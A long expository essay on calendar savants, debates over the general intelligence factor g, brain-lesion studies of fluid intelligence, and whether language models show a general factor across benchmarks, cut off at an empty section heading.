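Someone who knows that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday can work out the weekday of 18 November 2018. November starts on the same weekday as March, so 1 November 2015 was also a Sunday, as was the 15th, and the 18th was a Wednesday. Over the next three years the weekday moves forward by three days, plus one for the leap day in 2016, so 18 November 2018 was a Sunday. The 28-year rule then immediately gives 18 November 1990 as another Sunday.

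Savants seem to use such regularities, though most cannot explain their method. Hughes and colleagues note that calendar savants answer faster when the previous question was about a matching month, such as when 1 November follows 1 March. Young timed nine calendar calculators and concluded that they knew many of the calendar's rules, including the 14 calendars. All had studied calendars for a long time, and each could handle only a limited range of dates. They stuck to their methods even when changing them would have made the task easier.

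Beginners can quickly learn a simple version of calendar calculation. Hughes and colleagues taught three of the rules to 58 adults in an online session of about 35 minutes, using only dates in 2015. The group included 13 autistic savants, none of whom could already calculate dates. In the final test, the savants got about 74% of the questions right and the 35 people with neither autism nor a savant skill got about 77%. Guessing would have scored 14%. The savants were slower, taking about 18 seconds on the harder questions compared with 12. Hughes and colleagues think they were checking their answers, since savants in their survey reported a stronger need to get things "just right". If so, savants may differ from other people more in persistence than in initial talent for the task, though half an hour of training cannot show who would be best after ten years.

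Researchers disagree about how flexible the skill is. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* argues that savants master the laws of the calendar creatively. They can also answer questions in reverse, such as listing the years in which March begins on a Friday. This ability is good evidence against simple memorisation of dates but weaker evidence of broad reasoning, because March begins on a Friday in only two of the 14 possible calendars, and someone who knows which years use them can list those years. A person can use the calendar flexibly without being able to apply the skill to anything else.

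Evidence on whether calendar savants are good at ordinary arithmetic is mixed. Jarrett (2009) notes in *Calendar calculating savants with autism* that many struggle with maths, which makes it unlikely that they use complex formulas. But David Budge reported in the education magazine *TES* that the psychologist Richard Cowan had studied two young calendar calculators who were also exceptional at arithmetic. Neither finding settles whether practice with dates improves arithmetic. Cowan's pair may have been good with numbers before they took up calendars.

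Someone with strong general abilities can also reach the same performance by a different method. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) describes YV, a man with a postgraduate education in mathematics and no sign of autism, who could name the weekdays of up to 93 dates in a minute. A test of dates alone could not distinguish him from a savant who can do little else. YV could explain his method, which took on average four additions and three divisions per date. In a brain scanner, he correctly judged 97% of statements about dates near the present, but only 77% of those about dates in remote years such as 1760 or 2250. The dates near the present mainly engaged connections in visual and memory areas, while the remote ones engaged areas at the front of the brain. Minati and Sigala concluded that practice gradually replaces effortful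 calculation with memory.

### Whether savants refute general intelligence

The main evidence for the general factor, g, is that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. The psychologist Howard Gardner argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people instead have several fairly independent intelligences, such as musical and linguistic intelligence, each with its own brain systems. Savants were an important part of his case. If musical skill depended on general intelligence, a person with an IQ of 58 should not be able to play like Lemke. Gardner attributed the correlations between tests to test-taking skills, such as performing well under pressure.

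In an experiment that seems to support Gardner, Hermelin and colleagues compared five musical savants, whose average IQ was 59, with six children who had two years of musical training. The savants did better on five tasks that involved inventing music, and on tests of timing, balance and complexity. Hermelin's team concluded that music is one of several separate intelligences. Treffert agrees that the existence of savants "forcefully" supports the idea of more than one intelligence.

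Nettelbeck and Young (1996), in *Intelligence and savant syndrome*, reject that conclusion. They attribute savant performance to a sound but narrowly focused long-term memory and a specific aptitude for the skill. They conclude that savant skills "are not intelligent", and that Gardner exaggerates their relevance while disregarding clear evidence for a general factor. But they also criticise the psychologist Philip Vernon's theory, which places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy with more specific abilities beneath it, because they think it cannot explain how a skill could be so high independently of general intelligence. They propose combining two other theories to allow for specific aptitudes and for a general factor that need not come from a single underlying ability.

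This dispute is partly about how to define intelligence. Young's thesis is that savant skills do not threaten g because they are rigid and rule-based, and lack the creativity and flexibility that people generally associate with intelligence. If intelligence is defined to include flexibility, no narrow skill could count against g. Savant skills may also be less rigid than Young claims. Treffert once wrote that savants were not very creative but changed his mind after watching some of them for years. At a concert in 1989, a girl played Lemke a tune called "Mississippi Hotdog". He repeated it exactly and then improvised variations for five minutes.

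Practice is a more serious difficulty for Gardner's argument. When a savant beats a typical child at music but scores far lower on an IQ test, a single scale can explain the crossover only if the two turn ability into performance differently, and practice may make them do so. Someone who has spent most waking hours at a piano will play better than someone of the same general ability who has had weekly lessons. Practice alone probably can't explain Lemke's skill, since few people could play a concerto after one hearing however long they practised. But it could account for many splinter skills and some calendar skills.

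Savants refute the claim that nobody can excel at anything demanding without high general intelligence. But they are too rare to be strong evidence against the claim that one factor predicts most people's scores fairly well.

### "Savant" and "strange" AI systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word "savant" for AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that greatly exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. Unlike a chess program, a chatbot can deal with many subjects, so it has some general intelligence, but its mixture of strengths and weaknesses differs from a normal adult's. Schneider warns against expecting AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman, because a system might exceed people in important ways without ever resembling them.

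The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They point out that many autistic people object to the concept of savant syndrome, partly because of the stereotype it attaches to them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to contrast "familiar" intelligence, which resembles that of typical humans, with "strange" intelligence, which doesn't. An AI system may be strange in its behaviour, its inner workings or both. They expect AI to stay strange because its design and development have so little in common with ours.

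They mainly dispute the assumption that all minds can be ranked on a single scale, from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Any overall score must divide these into types and decide how much each type counts.
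4. No single way of doing so is correct, and different reasonable choices can give very different scores.
5. So no ranking on a single line is more than one arbitrary choice among many.

The two invented models from the discussion of averages illustrate step 4. Model A scored 80% in mathematics and 20% in coding, and Model B scored the reverse. Model A ranks first if mathematics counts for more than half of the total, and Model B ranks first if it counts for less.

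The choice of weights does not always matter, however. If one model beats another on every test, it will rank higher whatever the weights. The weights can change a ranking only when each model is ahead on something, and even then the change may be small if the scores mostly rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept this, writing that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Among current AI models the correlations are quite strong, judging by how well Epoch AI's single capability value fits most benchmarks. But those benchmarks cover a small share of possible tasks, and people chose them because the tasks matter to people.

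The argument also applies to inferences from a single test. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, sometimes mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid, whereas critics have treated the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally doubtful about inferring broad ability from a high IQ score. In people, skill at IQ puzzles may go along with other abilities, but we can't assume the same of an AI system.

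### Jagged intelligence

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the more popular term "jagged intelligence" for AI that can solve very hard problems but fail at easy ones. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 190 kiwis. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered questions than on the originals.

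Mitchell also describes a case that resembles the narrow, memory-based skill of some savants. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems, or close copies, were probably in its training data, so its score on them was weak evidence of how well it could program.

These examples involve older models, and newer ones are much stronger. But Mitchell points out that most benchmarks report only the share of questions a model answers correctly, which doesn't show whether it would still do well if the questions were changed slightly.

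A stricter test would give a model credit for a question only if it answered several versions of it correctly. Scores would fall somewhat by chance alone, since a model with an independent 2% chance of error on each version would get all five of five versions right about 90% of the time. A much larger fall would suggest that the changes between versions were causing mistakes, as they did in the Apple experiment.

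### Where the comparison with savants breaks down

Most savants have low general ability and one outstanding skill. A chatbot that solves very hard problems in many subjects but fails at some easy ones has high general ability and a few weaknesses, so its profile looks more like H.M.'s. A chess program fits the word "savant" better, but it is more extreme than any person, since it can only play chess. Even Lemke could take a tune from a stranger in his audience and make something new of it.

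A savant is an exception among people, whose abilities mostly go together to some degree, whereas almost every AI model is uneven by the standard Mitchell and Karpathy use when they call AI jagged, which is a comparison with people. Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. That may be true of how a single model handles variations on a question, but skills could still be related across models, as some invented scores show.

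| | Algebra | Reading clocks in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 50% | 95% |
| Model P | 70% | 40% |
| Model Q | 80% | 50% |
| Model R | 90% | 60% |
| Model S | 30% | 90% |

Models P, Q and R all look uneven compared with the adult, because they are better at algebra and much worse at clocks. But across the three models, the two scores have a correlation of +1, so one number for each model would predict both scores exactly. Unevenness that all models share does not weaken a general factor among them.

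Model S is the savant of this group. It averages 60%, and the pattern in the other three models predicts that a model with that average would score about 45% on clocks, half of what Model S scored. But its profile is the closest of the four to the adult's, so someone looking for skills that seem strange by human standards would probably pick the wrong models. Researchers looking for a savant among AI models need to compare each model with others of similar general ability. C.A. and Lemke both had skills that their IQs would not have predicted, but only Lemke's was good enough to fill a concert hall, so researchers also need to know how high a model's unusual skill is in absolute terms to judge whether it is dangerous.

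## The general factor in people and the brain damage that lowers it

When researchers say that Leslie Lemke played the piano far better than his IQ would predict, they assume that an IQ score helps predict abilities that the test did not measure. This assumption rests on a finding, now more than 120 years old, that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on the others. The correlations between tests are therefore nearly all positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Few of them doubt that it exists, but they disagree about its cause.

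### Spearman's schoolchildren

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested whether intelligence was related to sharp senses. He compared rankings of children's intelligence with how finely they could distinguish musical pitches, shades of light and weights. In a village school he had three rankings of intelligence, based partly on cleverness in class and common sense outside it, and three of sensory discrimination. The nine correlations between the two sets averaged only 0.38.

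Spearman thought that rough measurement had lowered this figure. Errors in one ranking have nothing to do with errors in another, so they blur any real relationship. He corrected for this by using the average correlations within each set of rankings:

corrected correlation = r(between the two sets) / √[r(within the first set) × r(within the second set)]

The intelligence rankings correlated with each other at 0.55 and the sensory ones at 0.25, so the corrected value is 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. Spearman concluded that the intelligence rankings had the same thing in common as the sensory rankings did.

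He tested the formula on a shooting target with numbered bands. A man and a woman each fired several times at the same series of bands. The man's results correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. The formula gave a corrected correlation of 1, which was right because they had aimed at the same bands.

At a preparatory school, Spearman compared musical talent and pitch discrimination with marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, and again got a corrected correlation of 1. He knew this was surprising, and remarked that asylums often contained "a surprising share" of musical talent. Only 22 of the pupils took music lessons. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, so a corrected value of exactly 1.00 was partly luck.

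Spearman used such results to propose that each test score is the sum of three parts: a general factor, g, shared by all tests; a specific factor that affects only that test; and chance. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor, so a test with a loading of 0.9 on g measures little else, while one with a loading of 0.2 measures mostly other things. The residual is the part of a score that g does not predict.

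If g is the only thing that tests share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Four invented tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 would correlate like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| B (0.8) | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| C (0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.35 |
| D (0.5) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | – |

In the table, test A correlates 1.4 times as strongly with C as with D (0.63 / 0.45), and so does test B (0.56 / 0.40). Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and treated it as the sign of a general factor.

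He found one exception himself. Two Latin exercises and two French ones did not fit, because each pair shared something the other lacked, which he put at 26%. Larger studies later found many such exceptions, and the strict theory failed. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, while keeping g as the leading one. Some place g at the top of a hierarchy, where it accounts for the correlations between the narrower factors.

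### How much of the variation one factor takes

Researchers usually judge a general factor by the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for. This share is simple to calculate when all the tests correlate equally. Suppose there are K tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at r. The total variance is K.

1. Add up each person's K scores. The variance of the sum is K + K(K − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes r.
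2. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum with the largest variance, and requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. With equal correlations above zero, the best weights are all equal, so each is 1/√K. This divides the variance by K and leaves 1 + (K − 1)r.
3. As a share of the total, the first component therefore takes (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or 67%, of the variance. For ten tests that correlate at 0.3, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10, or 37%. Each test's loading is the square root of that share, which is about 0.82 for the three tests and 0.61 for the ten.

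Part of that share would appear even if the tests were completely unrelated. The first component would still explain 33% of the variance in three such tests and 10% in ten, because it always explains at least an equal share. As the number of tests grows, the share falls towards r. Factor analysis in the strict sense excludes whatever is unique to each test, and would attribute 50% to the general factor in the first example and 30% in the second. Readers therefore need to know the number of tests and the method used to interpret a figure for "variance explained".

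The statistician Cosma Shalizi took this point much further in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). If every correlation in a table is positive, it follows algebraically that every test has a positive loading on the leading factor. Finding g therefore adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations. It is also unsurprising for one factor to account for a large share of the variance. When Shalizi generated 1,000 tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. He puts the usual figure for real intelligence tests at between a quarter and two-thirds, most often around a third.

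The choice of tests can also inflate the share of variance that one factor explains. In Shalizi's first random table, one factor explained 56% of the variance but described the second of the five tests poorly. Dropping that test raised the share to 68%. Test designers do something similar when they accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates well with existing ones.

This argument is correct, but it doesn't explain the positive manifold. Mathematics doesn't require vocabulary to correlate positively with solving visual puzzles. People might have had to trade one off against the other, but evidently they don't.

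### How many causes can look like one

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that the hierarchy of correlations, which Spearman took as proof of a general factor, does not prove there is one. If you throw some dice, then leave half of them lying and rethrow the others, the total of all the dice before the rethrow and the total after it correlate at one-half over many repetitions, because they have half their dice in common. More generally, if one total comes from n₁ dice and another from n₂, and they share s dice, their correlation is s / √(n₁n₂).

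Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used 145 dice to represent one boy's performance on ten tests. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards two to five, so the arrangement had no general factor. Yet its expected correlations differed by an average of only 0.016 from those of a second arrangement that did have one. Thomson estimated that it would take more than 1,000 pupils to tell the two apart. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Thomson warned readers not to conclude "hastily and illogically" that general ability was a fiction, because he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not settle the matter.

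Thomson chose that arrangement deliberately, but in his later sampling model each test draws on elements at random. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 independent elements and that each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, so they will correlate at about 250 / 500, or 0.5. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests would account for 55% of the variance. But each element has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of contributing to all ten tests, so on average about one element does. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general result that tests drawing on shares p and q of the elements have an expected correlation of √(pq), so a test that draws on more elements will have a higher loading.

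Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance and was enough to pass a standard statistical check. Data from real intelligence tests fail that check when only one factor is used. Shalizi therefore uses the model to argue that the usual evidence for g is weak, not to describe how people think.

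In Thomson's model the tests overlap, whereas in a more recent theory, called mutualism, the abilities are separate but help each other grow. A child with a good vocabulary understands more of a mathematics lesson, and a child who reasons well can guess the meaning of more new words. The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006 because they saw difficulties with both Spearman's and Thomson's models, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009).

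A version with two abilities shows how it works. Let c₁ and c₂ be the levels that the abilities would reach alone, and let m be the strength of the help each gives the other. The final levels are:

x₁ = c₁ + m·x₂
x₂ = c₂ + m·x₁

If c₁ is 100, c₂ is 80 and m is 0.2, the abilities end up at about 121 and 104. In a population where c₁ and c₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the final levels will correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), which is 0.38 when m is 0.2. Each person's development has produced a correlation that did not exist at the start, and with many abilities this produces a positive manifold without any general cause.

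Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. It holds that a test item needs several processes, some specific to a domain such as language or space and some more general, such as holding information in mind and keeping attention on a goal. The general processes are used in far more tests, so they produce most of the correlations. They also act as a bottleneck, because strength in one domain cannot make up for a failure of attention. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle but only a 50% chance of keeping track of its rules. The chance of solving it is 45%, and even perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 50%. In this theory, g is a summary of overlapping processes and does not cause anything itself.

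### What prediction and agreement can settle

Defenders of g answer first that it predicts outcomes outside the testing room. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) lists education, success at work, health and length of life among the outcomes predicted by fluid intelligence, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems. Tests of fluid intelligence tend to have high loadings on g. Tredoux complains that Thomson never addressed g's predictive power.

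Shalizi grants that IQ predicts things like grades and salaries but denies that this reveals a single cause. A score that combined IQ with physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, and nobody would think it measured one underlying thing. This seems right, because a sum of many useful abilities ought to predict performance at tasks that need many abilities, whether or not those abilities share a source.

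The other answer is that different sets of tests lead to the same g. In 2004 the psychologist Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported on 436 adults who had taken three different test batteries. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99 or higher. If g were an artifact of the chosen tests, the correlations should have been lower.

That agreement is good evidence that g is a stable feature of people's scores, but Thomson's model predicts it too. If each test draws on a random half of the elements, the total scores of two ten-test batteries would correlate at 0.91, or at 1 after correcting for what is specific to each test. Each battery covers almost the whole pool of elements, so both measure the pool's total.

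Tredoux's more interesting objection is that the sampling model does not get rid of g. Every element in the model can contribute to any test, so each is a small piece of general ability, and the formula √(pq) is the product of two loadings in another notation. Thomson's model does contain general ability if the term means only the total of a person's elements. But Spearman meant a single function, and a total of 1,000 independent parts is not a single function.

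In *Measuring mental capacity*, David Bartholomew and colleagues found that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Correlations between test scores therefore cannot show which model is right, but evidence from brain injury might help.

### Damage to the multiple-demand system

For a long time, damage to the frontal lobes seemed to have little effect on IQ. One reason is that a standard IQ test includes questions about vocabulary and general knowledge, which people answer largely from memory. Cipolotti and colleagues describe a small 1995 study in which John Duncan and colleagues gave patients a standard IQ test and a test of fluid intelligence. Three patients with frontal damage did much worse on the fluid intelligence test than on the IQ test, while five with damage elsewhere did not.

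Duncan later proposed that fluid intelligence depends on the multiple-demand system, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. According to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, activity in these regions also rises as people receive new instructions. Patients with major frontal damage can show "goal neglect", in which they understand the rules of a task but fail to follow them.

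Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), tested the idea on 80 patients. Damage inside the proposed multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not. However, regions that specialise in language lie right beside them, and many philosophers and psychologists have held that complex thought depends on language. Damage to the language regions might therefore have been the real cause.

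Eight years later, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, went back to the same 80 patients to separate the two. All had acquired their injuries as adults, at least two years before testing, and the damage was either in the frontal lobes or behind them, never in both. The position of the two systems varies from person to person, so the researchers mapped them with brain scans of healthy people:

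- For the multiple-demand system, they scanned 63 people who had to remember either four or eight locations in a grid, and looked for regions that were more active in the harder version.
- For the language system, they scanned 220 people who read sentences and lists of made-up words, and looked for regions that were more active for sentences.

Each map gave the proportion of people who showed activity at a given spot. The researchers then laid each patient's lesion over both maps. A cubic centimetre of damage at a spot where 60% of people showed multiple-demand activity counted as 0.6 cubic centimetres of damage to that system.

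Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so the researchers had to estimate what each had lost. They used data from 33 healthy people to predict each patient's score on two fluid intelligence tests from age and reading ability, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. To test language, they asked patients to say as many words as they could in a minute beginning with F, then A, then S. Scores on this verbal fluency test correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.41, so the researchers used only the part of each score that fluid intelligence did not predict.

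| Correlation with | Damage to multiple-demand system | Damage to language system |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.304 (p = 0.003) | 0.043 (p = 0.351) |
| Verbal fluency, with fluid intelligence removed | 0.171 (p = 0.066) | −0.275 (p = 0.007) |

A negative correlation means that patients with more damage did worse. More damage to the multiple-demand system was associated with a greater loss of fluid intelligence, and more damage to the language system with poorer fluency. Neither kind of damage was associated with the other deficit, and controlling for one hardly changed the correlation for the other. Woolgar and colleagues call this a double dissociation, though it is between correlations across a group, not between two patients.

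The total amount of brain lost can't explain this pattern by itself, because then both kinds of damage should have affected both tests. The difference between −0.304 and 0.043 also seems to be real. It is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two figures as independent, which is reasonable because the two kinds of damage were almost unrelated.

The effects are modest, however. A correlation of −0.304 means that damage to the multiple-demand system accounted for about 9% of the variation in patients' loss of fluid intelligence. Damage to the language system accounted for about 8% of the variation in fluency. The rest reflects errors in measuring patients' abilities and in estimating their ability before the injury, along with other factors such as damage to the fibres that connect distant regions.

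The p-values are also one-tailed, meaning the researchers counted only results in the direction they had predicted. This is legitimate when researchers fix the direction in advance, but it halves the p-value. The main result would still be significant under the stricter two-tailed test, with a p-value of about 0.006, but the result for the 44 patients with frontal damage would not, as its p-value would rise from 0.046 to about 0.09.

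The study's most important limit is that Woolgar and colleagues excluded anyone with overt aphasia, a serious loss of language after brain damage. The study therefore provides little evidence about how severe language damage affects reasoning, although the researchers cite other work on people with severe aphasia who can still think in complex ways. The researchers also estimated patients' earlier fluid intelligence from a reading test, which may have led them to understate some losses. If a language injury made a patient read worse, the estimate would be too low, and the measured loss would be too small.

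### A larger study points to the right frontal lobe

Cipolotti and colleagues tested more patients and reached a different conclusion about where the damage matters. They studied 227 people with a stroke, tumour or similar damage on one side of the brain, and 165 healthy people. Everyone took 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the person chooses the missing piece of a geometric pattern.

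| Group | Number of people | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.67 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.49 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 39 | 8.00 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 42 | 8.14 |

Only the two frontal groups did significantly worse than the healthy people, and the right frontal group did worse than the left. Among patients with right frontal damage, 43% scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, compared with 22% of those with left frontal damage. Roughly 7% of a healthy group would normally score that low.

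Patients with left frontal damage did worse on average than those with right frontal damage on a separate fluency test, in which they produced words beginning with S. This is the opposite order from the first test, and a single scale of how badly the frontal lobes are damaged cannot explain the reversal.

The results contradict Woolgar and colleagues' 2010 study on the multiple-demand system. After allowing for age and reading ability, the researchers found that the 153 patients whose damage reached the system did no worse on Raven's matrices than the 23 whose damage missed it. The extent of the damage made no difference either. Cipolotti and colleagues add that the 2010 study had only nine patients with damage confined to the parietal lobes. Their own study had 20 such patients and could not reproduce the strong parietal result.

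Cipolotti and colleagues' failure to find an effect is weaker evidence against Duncan's theory than it seems, and they say themselves that their results do not exclude it. A comparison with only 23 patients in one group can easily miss a moderate difference. They also measured damage as the percentage of each patient's lesion that lay inside the system. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the system therefore scores 100%, while one of 40 cubic centimetres with half its volume inside scores 50%, even though it has destroyed ten times as much of the system. Woolgar and colleagues measured the volume destroyed, which seems the better choice. Damage to one part of the system, in the right frontal lobe, did predict scores in the larger study.

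In both studies, frontal damage could lower fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere often did not. Their results differ on whether the parietal lobes matter and how strongly the effect is concentrated in the right hemisphere. The choice of test may explain some of these differences. In an earlier study by Cipolotti's group, only left frontal damage impaired performance on a verbal test of fluid intelligence, and only right frontal damage did so on Raven's matrices. If results depend on the test in this way, "fluid intelligence" may be a name for several abilities.

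Other researchers have tried to locate g itself by extracting it from many tests instead of relying on one kind of puzzle. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* used maps built from patients in Iowa to predict the scores of 101 people who had recently had a stroke. Predictions from the best map, which reflected both g and working memory, correlated with measured g at 0.42. This accounts for about 18% of the variation in g among the new patients, and predicting their scores is a stricter test than fitting those of the original patients. The researchers conclude that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, is an important part of what tests share.

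### Patient EVR, whose tests stayed high

The patient EVR did not manage well after brain surgery, although he should have if general ability depended on one system and that system was still intact. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio's original 1985 report on him. EVR had been careful and responsible. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides.

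After the operation, EVR lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised. He started an unwise business that went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he soon began a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of intelligence, language, attention and planning, and his measured intelligence was so high that people suspected him of faking.

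H.M.'s memory loss also did not lower his IQ, but an ordinary memory test revealed it immediately. EVR, by contrast, had hardly any low scores on standard tests. A profile of separate scores is no better than an average at revealing a deficit that none of the tests measures.

Researchers therefore had to invent new tests. In one, patients run a list of errands in a shopping centre while following some rules. Three patients with frontal damage worked inefficiently and broke the rules, and a later study linked the problem to the region that EVR had lost. In another, the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from four decks. Healthy people gradually learn to avoid the two decks that lose money in the long run, but patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing them.

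EVR is a single case, and the gambling task doesn't measure only what he lost, since damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes can also lower scores on it. But Schneider and Koenigs describe a study of 344 patients in which poor performance on the gambling task was associated mainly with ventromedial damage, while poor scores on other tests of planning and control were associated with damage to different frontal regions. This makes it unlikely that EVR was an exception.

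EVR might have had an undetected loss of fluid intelligence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* mentions that some researchers explain the normal IQs of frontal patients this way. Such a loss does account for some frontal problems. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reports that patients with frontal damage no longer differ from healthy people on verbal fluency or card sorting once researchers allow for fluid intelligence. But they still do worse at managing several tasks while keeping larger goals in mind, which is much closer to what went wrong in EVR's life.

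### A brain system is not a statistical factor

Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, use evidence from brain lesions to choose between theories of the positive manifold. They argue that damage to one area of the cortex lowers some abilities and leaves others unchanged, which counts against any theory in which a loss must spread to every related ability, including mutualism. They think the evidence fits either a general factor with separate specific factors beside it or one form of Thomson's model.

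The case against mutualism is weaker than they suggest. In the example with two abilities, suppose that an injury halves c₁ from 100 to 50. If the abilities kept supporting each other, the first would fall from 121 to 69, but the second would fall only from 104 to 94, a loss that a study of brain-damaged patients could easily miss. This support may also matter mainly in childhood, so an adult who learned mathematics through language may no longer need much language to do it.

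The lesion studies support the existence of a system for solving new problems that is partly separable from language and from whatever EVR lost. The evidence supports only partial separation because fluency and fluid intelligence were correlated among the patients, and the damage that researchers could measure explained only a small part of anyone's loss. The researchers have not found g in the brain, even though fluid intelligence tests have high loadings on g, because g describes a group and a lesion changes what one person can do.

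Suppose an illness damaged everyone's reasoning system equally and took 20 points off every person's score on every reasoning test. Everyone would reason worse, but the correlations between tests, the loadings and the share of variance that g accounts for would stay the same. Conversely, Thomson's model has a strong general factor but no single part of the mind whose loss would remove it. A general factor in the scores of schoolchildren or AI models is therefore no evidence that any of them contains a single component for general ability.

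## Whether language models have a general factor

Since 2023, researchers have used methods that Spearman pioneered to study language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test. They nearly always find a positive manifold, and usually one factor that accounts for more of the variation than g does in people. This factor may not be a general ability, because models' scores can rise and fall together for other reasons.

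### From three factors to one

The first study, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the team called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (here, completing ordinary text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the factors were far from independent. The three-factor description also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of psychology, as Burnell's team had expected with so few models. Kearns (2025) summarises these results in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

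Later that year, David Ilić reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance among 1,232 models. Ilić and Gignac studied the question more carefully in 2024, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Many of the 3,862 models they took from a public leaderboard were slightly altered copies of one another, so they tried three ways of removing near-duplicates. The strictest left 591 models, all scored on the same 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The two studies used different tests, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the factor had weakened.

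Even a dominant general factor may not be enough on its own. Ilić and Gignac had planned to place a general factor above four narrower ones taken from a theory of human intelligence, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor did not fit well either. They settled on a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, well below the 0.73 they found for models. Part of the gap comes from measurement error, which is smaller for models because some of their tests had thousands of questions and models don't get tired or lose concentration. The models' tests had a typical reliability (roughly, the correlation between two equivalent versions of a test) of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac estimate 0.75 to 0.80 for the parts of a standard human IQ test. Spearman's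 correction for measurement error would raise a human correlation of 0.48 to about 0.6 and the models' 0.73 to about 0.75, closing roughly half of the gap.

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability". They left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill picked up in training. Psychologists test intelligence with problems that are new to the person, but it is hard to know which problems are new to a model trained on much of the internet.

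### Neuropsychological tests for language models

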